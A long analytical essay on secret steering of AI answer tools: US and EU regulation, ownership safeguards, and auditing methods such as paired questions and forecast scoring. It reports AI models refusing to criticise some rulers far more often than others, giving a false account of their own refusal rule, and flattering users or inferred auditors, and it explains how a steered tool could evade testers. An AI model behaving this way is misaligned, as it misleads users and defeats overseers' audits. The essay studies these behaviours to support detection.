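On July 1, 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer-protection law, proposed a way to punish secret steering. Its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which has long banned unfair or deceptive business practices. To prove deception, the agency must show that a company's claim, omission or practice is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer in a way that matters.

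*FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains how the FTC applies this test to AI. Companies present their systems, openly or by implication, as tools designed to give users the best answer the technology allows, so users expect accuracy. A company that deliberately steers answers toward another objective without saying so may be deceiving users. Honest errors don't count as deception, but a company could still break the law by misrepresenting how often they occur.

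A company can avoid liability by disclosing its model's objectives. The disclosure has to be prominent enough to change what users expect, so a line in the terms of service may not be enough, and a single notice that later advertising contradicts may not be either. A railway company could openly run a chatbot that argues its side of a strike, but it could not sell the same chatbot as a neutral news service.

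The proposal also targets state laws that require companies to alter the "truthful outputs of AI models", which President Trump directed the FTC to address in Executive Order 14365 of December 2025. The FTC (2026) gave Colorado's AI Act as its example. The original version made companies responsible for avoiding outputs with a disparate impact, meaning outputs that leave one group worse off even if nobody intended it. Colorado revised the law in May 2026, but the FTC believes that a developer could still be liable when a customer uses its product in a discriminatory way, and the developer might adjust the product's answers to be safe. If it did so without telling users, complying with Colorado's law would be no defence, and the FTC considers such a state law invalid to the extent that it conflicts with federal law. *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law* (Rozen and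 Godoy, 2026) reported that a company that trains its chatbot to avoid discriminatory answers could therefore be breaking the law.

The commission approved the proposal by two votes to none. It has five seats, but Trump had dismissed its two Democratic members in March 2025. The public comment period closed on July 31. The Federal Register still listed the statement as a proposal at the end of August, and the commission does not appear to have issued a final version by early December.

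Adopting the policy statement would not create a new offence. Such statements are normally the least binding form of guidance an agency can issue, as BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026) points out, and the FTC would still have to persuade a court in each case. But the proposal may already be affecting how companies keep records. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* (2026) advises developers to consider whether they properly document decisions about steering, and an investigator would want those documents.

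### When the regulator decides what is ideological

Most prominent responses were hostile, and CyberScoop's *The FTC wants to regulate AI for ideological bias* describes opponents across the political spectrum. The ACLU (2026) objects to holding companies liable for trying to comply with state laws against discrimination. The libertarian Cato Institute shares the FTC's concern about those state laws but wants the agency to use its own powers with restraint.

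The FTC rejected a similar case in 2004, when the campaign group MoveOn asked it to investigate Fox News over the slogan "Fair and Balanced". The chairman, Timothy Muris, declined because nobody could evaluate the petition without evaluating the news itself. Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026), in *Comments of TechFreedom*, argue that a chatbot's promise of objectivity raises the same problem. They also cite *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court held that it is not the government's job to correct the balance of private expression.

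Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026) goes further and argues that the FTC calls "steering" what the Supreme Court calls "editing". Its example is Truthly, a chatbot that openly promotes a Catholic worldview and also promises to tell users the truth. If users found the two claims hard to reconcile, the disclosure could fail the FTC's own standards, and Truthly could face charges for giving the religious answers its customers wanted.

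The longest objection comes from three digital-rights groups, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, in *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026). They argue that developers have no unaltered model to go back to, because a newly trained model only continues text and isn't useful until people choose which answers it should prefer. They also point out that the FTC cites no survey of what users expect, and that its footnotes show companies making different promises. xAI markets Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion for unfiltered answers", while Anthropic describes Claude as trained to be safe, accurate and secure.

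Their most serious warning is about who would use the power. The FTC's examples of distortion are a developer correcting "historical injustices" and a company pursuing "equity". Both examples cast suspicion on one side of a political argument. A later commission could use the same authority against a model's answers on climate science or vaccines. Purnell and Thierer (2026), in *Comments of the R Street Institute*, a free-market think tank, also expect future administrations to use the authority against their opponents. They argue that enforcement would require officials to compare each company's stated ideology with its code and its answers.

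A government could capture a tool this way without bringing a case. A company that fears an investigation into its answers on immigration can soften them in advance, and journalists would find no order because no official gave one. Every American provider answers to the same agency and might make the same change, in which case comparing them would not reveal it. Inside Privacy (2026) lists changes made under political pressure among the conduct that could count as deceptive under the FTC's theory, but the president's appointees would have to bring a case against a company for doing what the president wanted.

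This objection is very strong against a general duty to be accurate or unideological, but weaker against a duty to keep specific promises that can be checked against records. In February 2025, Grok's prompt included an instruction to ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump. If xAI had promised that no such instruction existed, a court could have established the breach from the prompt and its date, without ruling on whether the critics were right. A company that publishes one system prompt and runs another makes a false statement that is just as easy to check. A hostile government could still choose which companies to investigate, but it would have to prove that a company broke a promise or made a false statement, not just allege bias.

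### The order on "woke AI"

The federal government has already tried to set rules about ideology in AI through its own purchasing. The executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (July 23, 2025) requires "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality", but only of language models that federal agencies buy. The neutrality principle bars developers from deliberately building partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them, according to Fox Rothschild's *New OMB Memo Imposes Detailed New Disclosure Requirement on Government Contractors* (2025).

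Supporters of legal duties can point to that exception because it rewards openness, since a vendor may be able to comply by disclosing its system prompt. The budget office's instructions of December 2025 also require agencies to ask vendors for a summary of how they trained the model, its known risks and its test scores. Employees who use the model must have a way to report violations. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* adds that agencies should, where practical, write these terms into existing contracts, and that the guidance expires in December 2027. The Department of Energy (2026) issued its own purchasing letter on the principles in May. A large customer can thus obtain documents that an ordinary user can't, without restricting what vendors sell to the public. The documents go to the agency, though, so the public may never see them.

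The same order is critics' best example of a government with an agenda. It lists ideas as objectionable, including critical race theory, unconscious bias and systemic racism. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) quotes Trump as saying that Americans "do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models" and urging all American companies to reject it. EFF regards the order as an attempt to strong-arm companies into changing their models. Training a separate model for the government is expensive, so a vendor that changes its model to win a contract may well give everyone else the changed version too.

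So far, the administration seems to have threatened penalties more than it has enforced them. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a Senate subcommittee that the consequences of selling the government an untruthful model were "pretty harsh". A commentary in Lawfare criticizes the administration for not imposing them. A company hoping for federal contracts might still adjust its model, but there is little evidence about whether any has.

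### Duties that don't judge the answers

Legislators could instead regulate what operators disclose and whom they take money from. *AI Transparency*, a paper from the Trump-allied America First Policy Institute, proposes that Congress require the largest developers to publish a system specification covering the model's training objectives and intended values, its policies on different kinds of content, and any later training that shapes its answers. The institute wants the public to know where a company has set the "ideological dial", but does not want the government to set it.

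Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF, which condemned the FTC's proposal, support part of this. They think a law requiring companies to publish their system prompts might survive a constitutional challenge, because the text already exists and a company would not have to profess any belief. They also cite a study in which 89% of participants favoured some disclosure of prompts. The institute and these groups are so different that their agreement counts for more than support from either side alone. But the institute also wants developers to publish their scores for ideological neutrality, while the three groups consider current benchmarks too unreliable for a legal mandate.

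A specification describes only what a company says it intends. In August 2025, a whistleblower gave Reuters a 200-page internal document from Meta that permitted its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta removed the passages after journalists asked about them. If the law had required a public specification, Meta might have dropped the passages earlier, or published a more respectable version and kept the real one for its staff. The law would therefore need to penalize false specifications and protect employees who reveal them.

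A duty to report changes would be easier to enforce. Legislators could make the public log described earlier compulsory and set a deadline for entries, perhaps an hour for changes to prompts. A regulator would check whether each entry exists and matches the running service, without having to judge the change itself. The same law could require operators to log any official request to alter answers. The White House has endorsed a related idea. Its March 2026 policy framework, as the three groups describe it, would let Americans seek redress when a federal agency tries to dictate what AI platforms tell them.

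A legal duty is easiest to defend when it targets paid favourable treatment. The FTC has long expected search engines to label results that advertisers paid for, and Szóka and colleagues accept that hidden payments behind a chatbot's product advice may be deceptive. In 1960, after record companies had secretly paid disc jockeys to play their songs, Congress required such payments to be disclosed on air. A stricter rule for news tools would forbid operators from accepting any benefit in return for more favourable answers about a person, company or party. Investigators could trace payments without judging the answers. Indirect favours, such as a helpful regulation, would be harder to investigate, and the rule would not stop an owner from ordering its own company to give favourable answers.

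A disclosure rule can also involve political choices. In its comment *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), the Foundation for Defense of Democracies calls the FTC's proposal an important step and asks for labels on answers that rely heavily on media controlled by adversarial governments. Companies would not have to judge whether the information was true, but somebody would have to decide which governments are adversaries. A label that covers Russia's state media but not a friendly government's would influence readers too.

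Whistleblower protection supports all the other duties, because employees may see instructions that outsiders can only infer. The America First Policy Institute wants to protect whistleblowers from retaliation and perhaps give them a share of any penalty, as American securities law does. Under that law, informants in large cases can receive 10% to 30% of what the regulator collects. The institute would let employees report to the federal justice and commerce departments or to state authorities. The state option is valuable because an employee who has seen a secret request from the federal government may not want to report it to a federal department.

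| Duty | What an investigator would have to prove | How a captor could get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a specification and prompts | The published text differs from the one in use | Put the slant in the weights and describe it vaguely |
| Report changes | A change has no matching log entry | Log a retrained model as a routine update |
| No paid favourable treatment | Somebody gave the operator a benefit in return | Buy the operator, or return the favour indirectly |
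| Protect whistleblowers | The company punished an employee for a report | Let very few people know about the steering |

### What European law requires

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

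The ban is much narrower than it sounds. The authorities would have to show that the technique appreciably impaired people's ability to make an informed decision, led them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and caused or was likely to cause significant harm. The ban might cover a tool that urged sick people to stop taking their medicine. It probably would not cover one that slightly favored the employer in thousands of strike summaries, because nobody could show which decisions the tool had changed.

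The Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to document their models and publish a summary of the training data, but it does not require them to publish system prompts. A voluntary code that accompanies the Act lists harmful manipulation among four major risks that developers of the most powerful models should assess. xAI signed the code's safety chapter in 2025, and Meta refused to sign any of the code.

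A different law, the Digital Services Act, requires audits. Its strictest rules apply to online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies must assess the risks their services pose to elections and public debate, pay for an independent audit every year and give approved researchers access to data. The auditor checks whether the company has met these duties, not whether its answers are slanted.

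Legislators wrote the law for services that carry or find other people's content, so it fits a chatbot that searches the web better than one that answers only from its weights. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025, well above the threshold, and the Commission began to consider whether to designate it. The law covers Grok's replies on X more easily because X was already a designated platform. In January 2026, the Commission opened an investigation into how X had deployed Grok.

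Enforcement has been slow. In December 2025, two years after opening the case, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data. An investigation that long may deter later attempts to capture an operator, but it can't correct a misleading AI summary in time for an election.

### Making a takeover slow and visible

Ownership rules are meant to stop a captor before it controls the prompts and weights. News organisations have used them for decades, and the news agency Reuters has one of the oldest sets. In 1941 its owners adopted principles meant to keep it out of the hands of any one interest, group or faction. When Reuters sold shares to the public in 1984, it gave a body of trustees a "founders share", which let them outvote all other shareholders if anyone tried to take control. The company's rules also barred anyone from owning 15%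 or more of the company.

No hostile buyer has taken control of Reuters since. But when the Canadian company Thomson offered to buy it in 2007, the trustees waived the limit and the buyer agreed to uphold the principles. The Thomson family's holding company ended up with about 53% of the combined business. The safeguard gave the trustees time and bargaining power and made the exception public, but it did not keep ownership dispersed.

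A promise from a new owner offers less protection. When Rupert Murdoch bought *The Times* of London in 1981, he agreed not to dismiss its editor without the approval of independent directors. The editor, Harold Evans, resigned under pressure about a year later. The directors could veto a dismissal, but an owner may not need one if he can make the job so unbearable that the editor resigns.

Some AI companies have adopted comparable arrangements. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and can choose most of its directors, but a large enough majority of shareholders can change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. xAI registered in Nevada as a public benefit corporation, a type of company that must consider the public interest as well as profit. In August 2025, CNBC reported that xAI had given up that status by May 2024.

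A stronger charter would require public notice and a waiting period, perhaps 90 days, before anyone could take control or amend the charter. Outsiders could use that time to save the tool's answers to contested questions, and newsrooms that depended on the tool could arrange a replacement. The charter could also give the trustees the power to approve changes to the system prompt, which would be more specific to defend than an editor's independence. But a rule about takeovers wouldn't constrain an owner who has controlled the company since its founding, as Musk has with xAI.

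## Can a slanted answer be told from an honest one?

Outsiders who save a tool's answers before a takeover can check later ones against them to see what changed. They may still disagree about whether the change was for the worse. If the old summaries of a strike gave more space to the union and the new ones give more to the company, the new owner may have introduced a slant or removed one. To decide which, somebody has to say what an unslanted summary would look like, and people on opposite sides of the strike will give different answers.

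### Attempts to define neutrality

*Political Neutrality in AI is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) argues that no AI system can be truly neutral about politics. A moderate view is still a political view, and taking no position tends to help whichever side is already stronger. Judging a tool by its effects or its maker's intentions doesn't solve the problem, because nobody can reliably predict the effects or be sure of the intentions. Neutrality is also hard to achieve in practice, because the people who wrote the training text and rated the model's answers had opinions.

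Fisher and colleagues still think developers should try to be neutral. They borrow the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and describe eight ways to get closer to it. For example, a tool can refuse political questions, sidestep them, present all reasonable views or label its own bias. Each method has drawbacks. Refusals frustrate users, and a tool that refuses only one side's requests is biased overall, even if each refusal looks impartial. A tool that gives every view equal space may make a weak one look as credible as a strong one.

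In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, Stray (2025), a scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, agrees that AI can't be free of values but thinks people can still measure how neutral an answer is. Stray would ask people on each side of a dispute whether an answer fairly includes their view among others. Among answers that both sides approve of at the same rate, the most neutral is the one with the highest rate, which Stray calls maximum equal approval. Suppose 80% of a union's supporters and 30% of the company's approve of one summary of a strike, 55% of each group approve of a second, and 20% of each approve of a third. The second summary is the most neutral. The idea comes from Wikipedia, whose editors try to describe a dispute so that all the main participants agree that the text presents their views accurately.

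Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a survey to test whether answers like this exist in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*. They took 200 questions about 20 divisive American issues from Reddit posts, and five models answered them normally. One of the models, GPT 5.4, also wrote answers that argued for only one side, and balanced answers with a short paragraph for each side. The researchers then had 7,434 Americans rate four answers each, and converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

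People on the more conservative side of an issue rated the balanced answers 0.68 on average, and people on the more liberal side rated them 0.69. Each side rated answers that argued only for its own position just slightly higher, at 0.74 and 0.75 respectively. The liberal side rated the normal answers from GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama higher than the conservative side did. GPT had the largest gap, with 0.72 from liberals and 0.60 from conservatives. Grok had almost no gap, but both sides gave it only about 0.60.

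Some hard cases don't show up in the averages. On abortion, conservatives' approval fell by 26 points when an answer gave the other side as well as their own. One participant rejected a balanced answer about school vouchers because "There are not two sides of this coin".

Readers can't object to an omission they don't know about, which is the more serious weakness for detecting capture. The survey covered disputes about values, such as whether to keep the death penalty, rather than disputes about facts. A summary of the strike could leave out a safety report that neither side's supporters had heard of, and both groups might approve of the summary. Stray expects people who care about accuracy to reject answers that lack important evidence, but they can only do so if they know the evidence exists.

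### Comparing a tool with itself

Testers can sometimes detect steering even when nobody agrees on what a neutral answer is. A captor wants the tool to treat some person, company or country differently, so a tester can check whether the tool applies the same standard to that subject as to a similar one. Uniform neutrality, one of the eight methods that Fisher and colleagues describe, sets a similar requirement. Under it, the tool should give about the same answer to the same input, whatever background information comes with it.

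A paired-question test, which Forethought calls a flip test, uses two questions that differ only in whose interest is at stake. The public test set *epistemic-bench* includes a version that attaches the same position to different companies to see whether a model favours its own maker.

Suppose a railway company has bought a news tool. A tester asks the tool, "The company says 80% of its trains ran during the strike, and the union says 50%. Whose figure is more reliable?" The tester asks this twice, naming the tool's new owner as the company in one version and a different railway in the other, and changes nothing else. Across 100 such disputes, the tool picks the company's figure 75 times when the company is its owner and 60 times when it is the other railway.

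In 50 disputes the tool backed the company in both versions, and in 15 it backed the company in neither. Only the remaining 35, where its answer changed, help measure the effect of the name. In 25 of these, the tool sided with the company only when the company was the owner, and in 10 only when the company was the other railway. If the name made no difference, a split at least that uneven would happen less than 2% of the time. The tester didn't need to know how many trains ran or define neutrality.

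This would show a slant, but not that it was deliberate. The owner may publish better figures than the other railway, or the training text may describe the owner more favorably. Deliberate steering becomes the more likely explanation if other companies' tools show no such gap, or if the gap appeared in the week after the purchase.

#### Criticising kings and presidents

The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, used matched requests in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (March 2026). Researchers sent ten models the same seven requests about leaders and institutions in ten places. Five, including China, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, enforce laws against criticising the authorities. The other five, including Britain, Japan and the United States, have no such laws or rarely enforce them. The researchers made each request five times and collected 13,524 responses.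 When asked for a protest flyer or a satirical poem, the models refused 14% of requests about the freer places and 34% of requests about the restrictive ones.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a flyer criticising King Charles III all five times it was asked, and refused all five times to write one criticising King Vajiralongkorn of Thailand. If the choice of king made no difference, the chance of all five refusals falling on the same king would be 2 in 252, or 0.8%. Matched requests can also show that a model's explanation is false. One refusal to criticise Turkey's president included the claim that the model's rule "applies to any political figure, regardless of country", but the model wrote all five flyers about President Trump.

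The Oversight Board says it can't determine the cause. The two kings differ in more than their interests, because a Thai who criticises the king may go to prison. A model might refuse in order to protect the user, although these requests came from an address in Australia. This explanation fits the answers to another question, in which models that advised against joining a protest in a restrictive country often warned of the danger rather than praising the government.

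Several competing companies' models showed the same pattern, which makes a shared cause, such as similar training text or similar safety training, more likely than several separate captures. Grok 4 Fast refused none of these requests in either group, so the pattern isn't inevitable. A company that had secretly agreed to protect a foreign king could produce the same numbers as a cautious one. A tester could help distinguish the two by adding a ruler with equally harsh laws from a country where the company does no business. If the model criticises that ruler freely, concern for the user's safety is a poor explanation for its other refusals.

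### Different answers for different people

In an essay for Forethought, Lukas Finnveden suggests measuring how much a tool contradicts itself across different audiences. If it tells company supporters that a strike is collapsing and union supporters that the strike is holding firm, it must be misleading someone.

But tools do this even when nobody has captured them, because models tend to flatter their users. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on ten contentious topics in the United States, Britain and Australia. When a user stated a political ideology, the answers moved toward it.

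A model's answers to political questions can change greatly depending on the political identity the asker claims. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, collected 30,990 responses from six models to questions from political surveys, focusing on 500 questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ most. When the asker gave no identity, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats on 70% to 77% of these questions, depending on the model. When the asker began with "As a conservative Republican", that share fell to between 14% and 43%. Claiming to be a progressive Democrat raised it only to between 85% and 93%.

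The models may have shifted only slightly to the left partly because they had little room to move further. But they also seem to have guessed who was asking. When Törnberg and Schimmel asked them to describe the person behind an unsigned question, 94% of the replies named a researcher, a pollster or an academic, often because of the multiple-choice format. In 75% of cases, the models said this person wanted to hear the answer Democrats prefer. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that the models lean left under the usual test conditions, but think part of the measured lean is an attempt to please the tester.

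The Princeton experiment described earlier found a much smaller shift when ChatGPT drew on users' real histories, so tests that state a party outright may exaggerate the shift in ordinary use. Still, a tester who asks every question anonymously learns how the tool answers only one kind of user. If a model can recognise a survey from its format, a captured operator's software can too, so test questions should look like ordinary requests.

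A tester can separate flattery from steering by tracking the average score of a tool's answers as well as the gap between the scores for each side's supporters. Suppose a scale runs from −10 (favours the union) to +10 (favours the company). Before an update, union supporters get answers that average −3 and company supporters get +3. If the scores change to −5 and +5, the tool flatters more, but its overall average is still zero. If they change to −1 and +5, the gap is the same, but both groups get answers two points more favourable to the company, which a new owner would have a reason to want.

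### Whether people know more afterwards

A tool can pass both tests and still mislead people, for instance by leaving out the same facts for everyone. Finnveden also proposes testing the users. If people get worse at answering questions about a subject after discussing it with a tool, the tool may be systematically misleading them.

To test the news tool's coverage of the strike, researchers could randomly assign people to use the tool or to read the original articles for the same amount of time. Everyone would then take a quiz on matters of record, such as what the union demanded and what the company last offered. If tool users do worse on all kinds of questions, the tool is probably a poor summariser. If they do as well as the readers on facts that help the company but worse on facts that help the union, something is slanting what they learn. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from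 60% correct answers to 50%, the researchers would need nearly 400 people in each group.

This test is better than measuring whether a tool changes people's opinions. Stray describes an experiment from early 2024 in which conversations with several models made people up to two percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Joe Biden. That alone doesn't show that the models misled anyone, because people should change their minds when they hear a good argument. A model trained never to change anyone's vote would have to hide good arguments or even lie. Measuring what people know avoids this problem, but only for questions with agreed answers. It also takes weeks and has to start again for each subject, so it suits an occasional audit better than daily monitoring.

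### How far current models lean

In 2025, researchers at Stanford and Dartmouth asked 10,007 Americans to judge the slant of 24 models' answers on 30 political topics. The participants compared answers side by side without knowing which model had written them, and made 180,126 evaluations in total (Polarization Research Lab, *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, 2025).

*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that on 18 of the 30 questions, people thought nearly all the models leaned left. Both Republicans and Democrats saw this lean, though Republicans saw a stronger one. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived lean, followed by those of Musk's xAI. The perceived lean of OpenAI's models was about four times that of Google's, which people on average couldn't distinguish from neutral.

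The xAI result is a good reason not to infer intentions from a measured lean. American raters placed the model on the left, which they would hardly have done if its owner had successfully steered it toward his own views. The study can show that people perceive a slant, but not who caused it or whether the answers are accurate. Andrew Hall, one of the researchers, acknowledges that an answer can be correct without seeming neutral, or seem neutral without being correct. A short instruction to be neutral also made the answers seem less slanted, so an operator could presumably make them seem more slanted with an instruction to favour one side.

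#### Six models before the Swedish election

*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, tested six models with writing tasks instead of multiple-choice questions. The team combined each of 107 political propositions, mostly from Swedish voter guides, with 77 tasks, such as writing a speech, a news article or a LinkedIn post. For each combination, they wrote a neutral request, one in favour of the proposition and one against it. They sent 148,302 requests in all, 24,717 to each model, in roughly the six weeks before the September 2026 election, and 98.7% produced usable text.

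Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorted the texts by how strongly they supported or opposed each proposition, and the researchers converted the results to a scale from −2 to +2. They compared the models' positions with those of Sweden's eight parliamentary parties on 97 of the issues. All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, but the differences between parties were too small to be statistically reliable.

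Grok stood out on some subjects. It scored +1.22 on requiring health and education staff to report undocumented migrants, while the other five models averaged −0.03. It was also the only model to oppose a third legal gender, scoring −0.46 against an average of +0.83. It scored +1.92 on repealing Sweden's Gender Recognition Act, while the others averaged +0.79.

The two gender propositions work as a rough paired question because a conservative would reject a third legal gender but support the repeal. Models tend to write in favour of whatever they are asked about, and none of the six mostly opposed any proposition that the researchers had phrased neutrally, so high support for one proposition may only mean that a model is agreeable. But Grok leaned in the conservative direction on both, which agreeableness can't explain.

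In Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), the researcher Moa Johansson connects these results to Musk's stated wish to bring Grok closer to his own views. That is plausible, and the contrast with the American raters of 2025 would fit a shift to the right by Grok since then. But the two studies used different countries, questions, model versions and scales, so they can't show that Grok shifted. Even if it did, Musk has been open about some of his aims, so the shift might not count as steering. The human check of Gemini's sorting was also unfinished when the study came out, which matters because one of the six models Gemini judged was another version of Gemini.

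A model can show no party bias across 97 issues and still be steered on one of them. Shifting a model by two full points on a single issue would change its average distance from any party by at most 0.02, while the gap between Claude's nearest and farthest parties was 0.31. Detecting steering therefore requires examining the issues one at a time, starting with those on which somebody powerful has something to gain.

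### Checking a summary

A tester can check a summary sentence by sentence against its sources. Forethought's sketches include a button for checking whether a paper actually says what is claimed, and a stricter test that scores every claim a careful reader could take from the text, including implied ones. These checks catch invented figures and misquotations but not a misleading selection of true facts, and Stray notes that even the most biased media rarely lie outright.

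To find omissions, the tester needs a list of the points the summary could have included, and should write it before seeing the summary. Suppose six articles about a strike contain eight important points that help the company and eight that help the union. The summary includes six of the company's points and three of the union's. This is only weak evidence of slant, because a tool that chose nine of the 16 points at random would include at least six of the company's about 16% of the time. If 20 summaries of different strikes showed the same proportions, chance would no longer be a serious explanation.

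The company's points may have been more newsworthy, in which case a sensible editor would have chosen more of them. The tester can allow for this by doing the same count for strikes at a different railway, or by giving the same articles to other tools. Neither the list nor a replayed answer can show that a relevant article is missing.

### Checking a verdict

Verdicts on claims have a clearer standard, because a tester can compare each one with the evidence. But a set of correct verdicts can still mislead. Suppose a union and a company each make 100 false claims, and an automatic fact-checker examines 60 of the union's and 20 of the company's, correctly rejecting all 80. Readers will see three times as many falsehoods from the union and may conclude that it is less honest.

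When users choose the claims, as they do when they ask Grok about a post on X, the tool has less control over what it checks. It can still favor one side by checking a minor detail in that side's post and the main argument in the other's, or by saying the evidence is unclear whenever a true verdict would embarrass its owner. A tester can look for this by submitting random samples of claims from both sides and comparing how often the tool is right and how often it declines to decide.

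### Scoring a forecast

Forecasts are the only one of the three outputs that events themselves will eventually mark right or wrong. The usual measure is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where an event that happens counts as 1 and one that doesn't counts as 0. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. If *p* is the true probability and *q* is the forecast:

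expected Brier score = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

The forecaster can't reduce the first part, which comes from luck. The second part is zero only when the forecast equals the true probability, so a forecaster who wants the best expected score has to report honestly.

Suppose a tool correctly puts the chance that a strike will succeed at 70%, and its captured operator publishes 60% to discourage the strikers. The honest forecast has an expected Brier score of 0.21, and the shaded one has 0.22, which is worse by 0.01.

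An operator can easily hide a loss of accuracy that small. If it slants 20 forecasts out of 1,000, the tool's average score gets worse by 20 × 0.01 / 1,000, or 0.0002. With 1,000 questions like this one, luck alone typically moves the average by about 0.006, or 30 times as much. A captured tool could lead a public ranking of forecasters and still mislead people about the few questions its operator cares about.

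A tester who suspects particular questions, and has the honest 70% forecasts to compare with the published ones, can do better. Each time an event happens, the evidence in favour of 70% over 60% is multiplied by 0.7/0.6, or about 1.17. Each time one doesn't, it is multiplied by 0.3/0.4, or 0.75. The average gain per question is:

0.7 × ln(0.7/0.6) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.4) ≈ 0.0216

Odds of 20 to 1 correspond to ln(20), or about 3.00, so the tester needs about 139 outcomes (3.00 / 0.0216) to reach them, and far fewer if the lie is larger.

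| Published forecast, when 70% is honest | Expected cost per question | Outcomes needed for expected evidence of 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.0025 | 533 |
| 60% | 0.01 | 139 |
| 50% | 0.04 | 37 |
| 40% | 0.09 | 17 |

Even with 139 outcomes, luck would make the shaded forecasts look better than the honest ones about one time in ten. If the operator shaded only 20 questions, the tester could expect evidence of only about 1.5 to 1, even after all 20 outcomes were known.

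The tester can also compare the operator's forecasts with an independent forecaster's, without waiting for the outcomes. If each forecast were equally likely to be higher or lower than the independent one, and the questions were unrelated, the chance that all 20 forecasts on the suspect questions would be lower is about one in a million. The other 980 questions can show whether the operator's forecasts are usually lower anyway. Honest forecasts for comparison could come from a rival service, a saved copy of the model, or the same model run without the operator's instructions. Time-stamped records would prevent the operator from changing its forecasts later.

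This comparison shows that the operator disagrees with other forecasters in a direction that suits its owner, but not who is right, because the operator may know something they don't. The tool's stated reasons may help settle that. If the tool cites the same evidence as the other forecasters but gives a lower number only when that benefits its owner, it is hard to believe that the operator knows more.

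### Trials with slants of known size

Running the blind trials described earlier with slants of several known sizes could settle much of the dispute over whether testers can recognise slant or will only find their own opinions. One version might leave half of the union's demands out of its summaries, another a fifth and a third version a twentieth. Forecasting versions would shade selected answers by 10, 5 or 2 points.

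The referee should also include versions that are unusual but honest, such as one that reads mainly regional newspapers or one that writes very short summaries. If testers flag these as often as the slanted ones, the sceptics are right that testers are detecting difference rather than steering. The method is worth using, even though nobody has defined neutrality, if testers find most of the large slants and rarely flag an honest version.

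The earlier auditing experiments did not measure the smallest slant in the news that testers could catch. Suppose testers catch 18 of 20 versions that drop half of the union's demands, but only 4 of 20 that drop one in twenty of the demands, and wrongly flag 3 of 20 honest versions. They can detect the large slant, but they flag the small one barely more often than they flag honest versions. Publishing all three figures would let readers judge how much slant a tool could still have after these testers had cleared it.

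## Will users notice a warning and act on it?

Testers who find a slant in a news tool protect its users only if the users hear about it and then rely on the tool less. Experiments suggest that most people can't tell when a tool is pushing them toward a view, which makes a warning more important.

### Influence that people don't notice

Jakesch and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. The rest had an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-3 that suggested how to continue their text. For half of these participants, the researchers secretly instructed the assistant to argue that social media is good, and for the other half, that it is bad. Independent judges then labelled each finished sentence. People with the favourable assistant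 were about twice as likely as the unaided group to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had an equally large effect in the other direction.

The assistants also changed what people said they believed. In a survey after the task, 45% of those whose assistant favoured social media said it is good for society, compared with 35% of those who had no assistant. People who finished in under 160 seconds were influenced most in their writing, but those who took four to six minutes still leaned toward the assistant's view, so laziness explains only part of that effect.

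Few participants noticed that the assistant's suggestions were unbalanced. Only 10% of those who agreed with the assistant said so, compared with 30% of those who disagreed, and more than half of those who disagreed still called the suggestions balanced and reasonable. The people whose views a captor reinforces are therefore the least likely to complain, which is another reason to recruit testers who oppose those views.

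Noticing bias may not help much either. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024), 299 Democrats and Republicans divided a city's spare money among four services, consulted a chatbot and then revised their budgets. Some chatbots had secret partisan instructions. Democrats who consulted the conservative one cut education's share by an average of 5.7 percentage points and welfare's by 2.7, and gave the money to veterans' services and public safety. Participants who recognised the bias were not less affected by it, while those who said they knew more about AI were slightly less affected. The researchers could not randomly assign who recognised the bias or who knew more about AI, so other differences between people may explain both results.

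### When a warning helps

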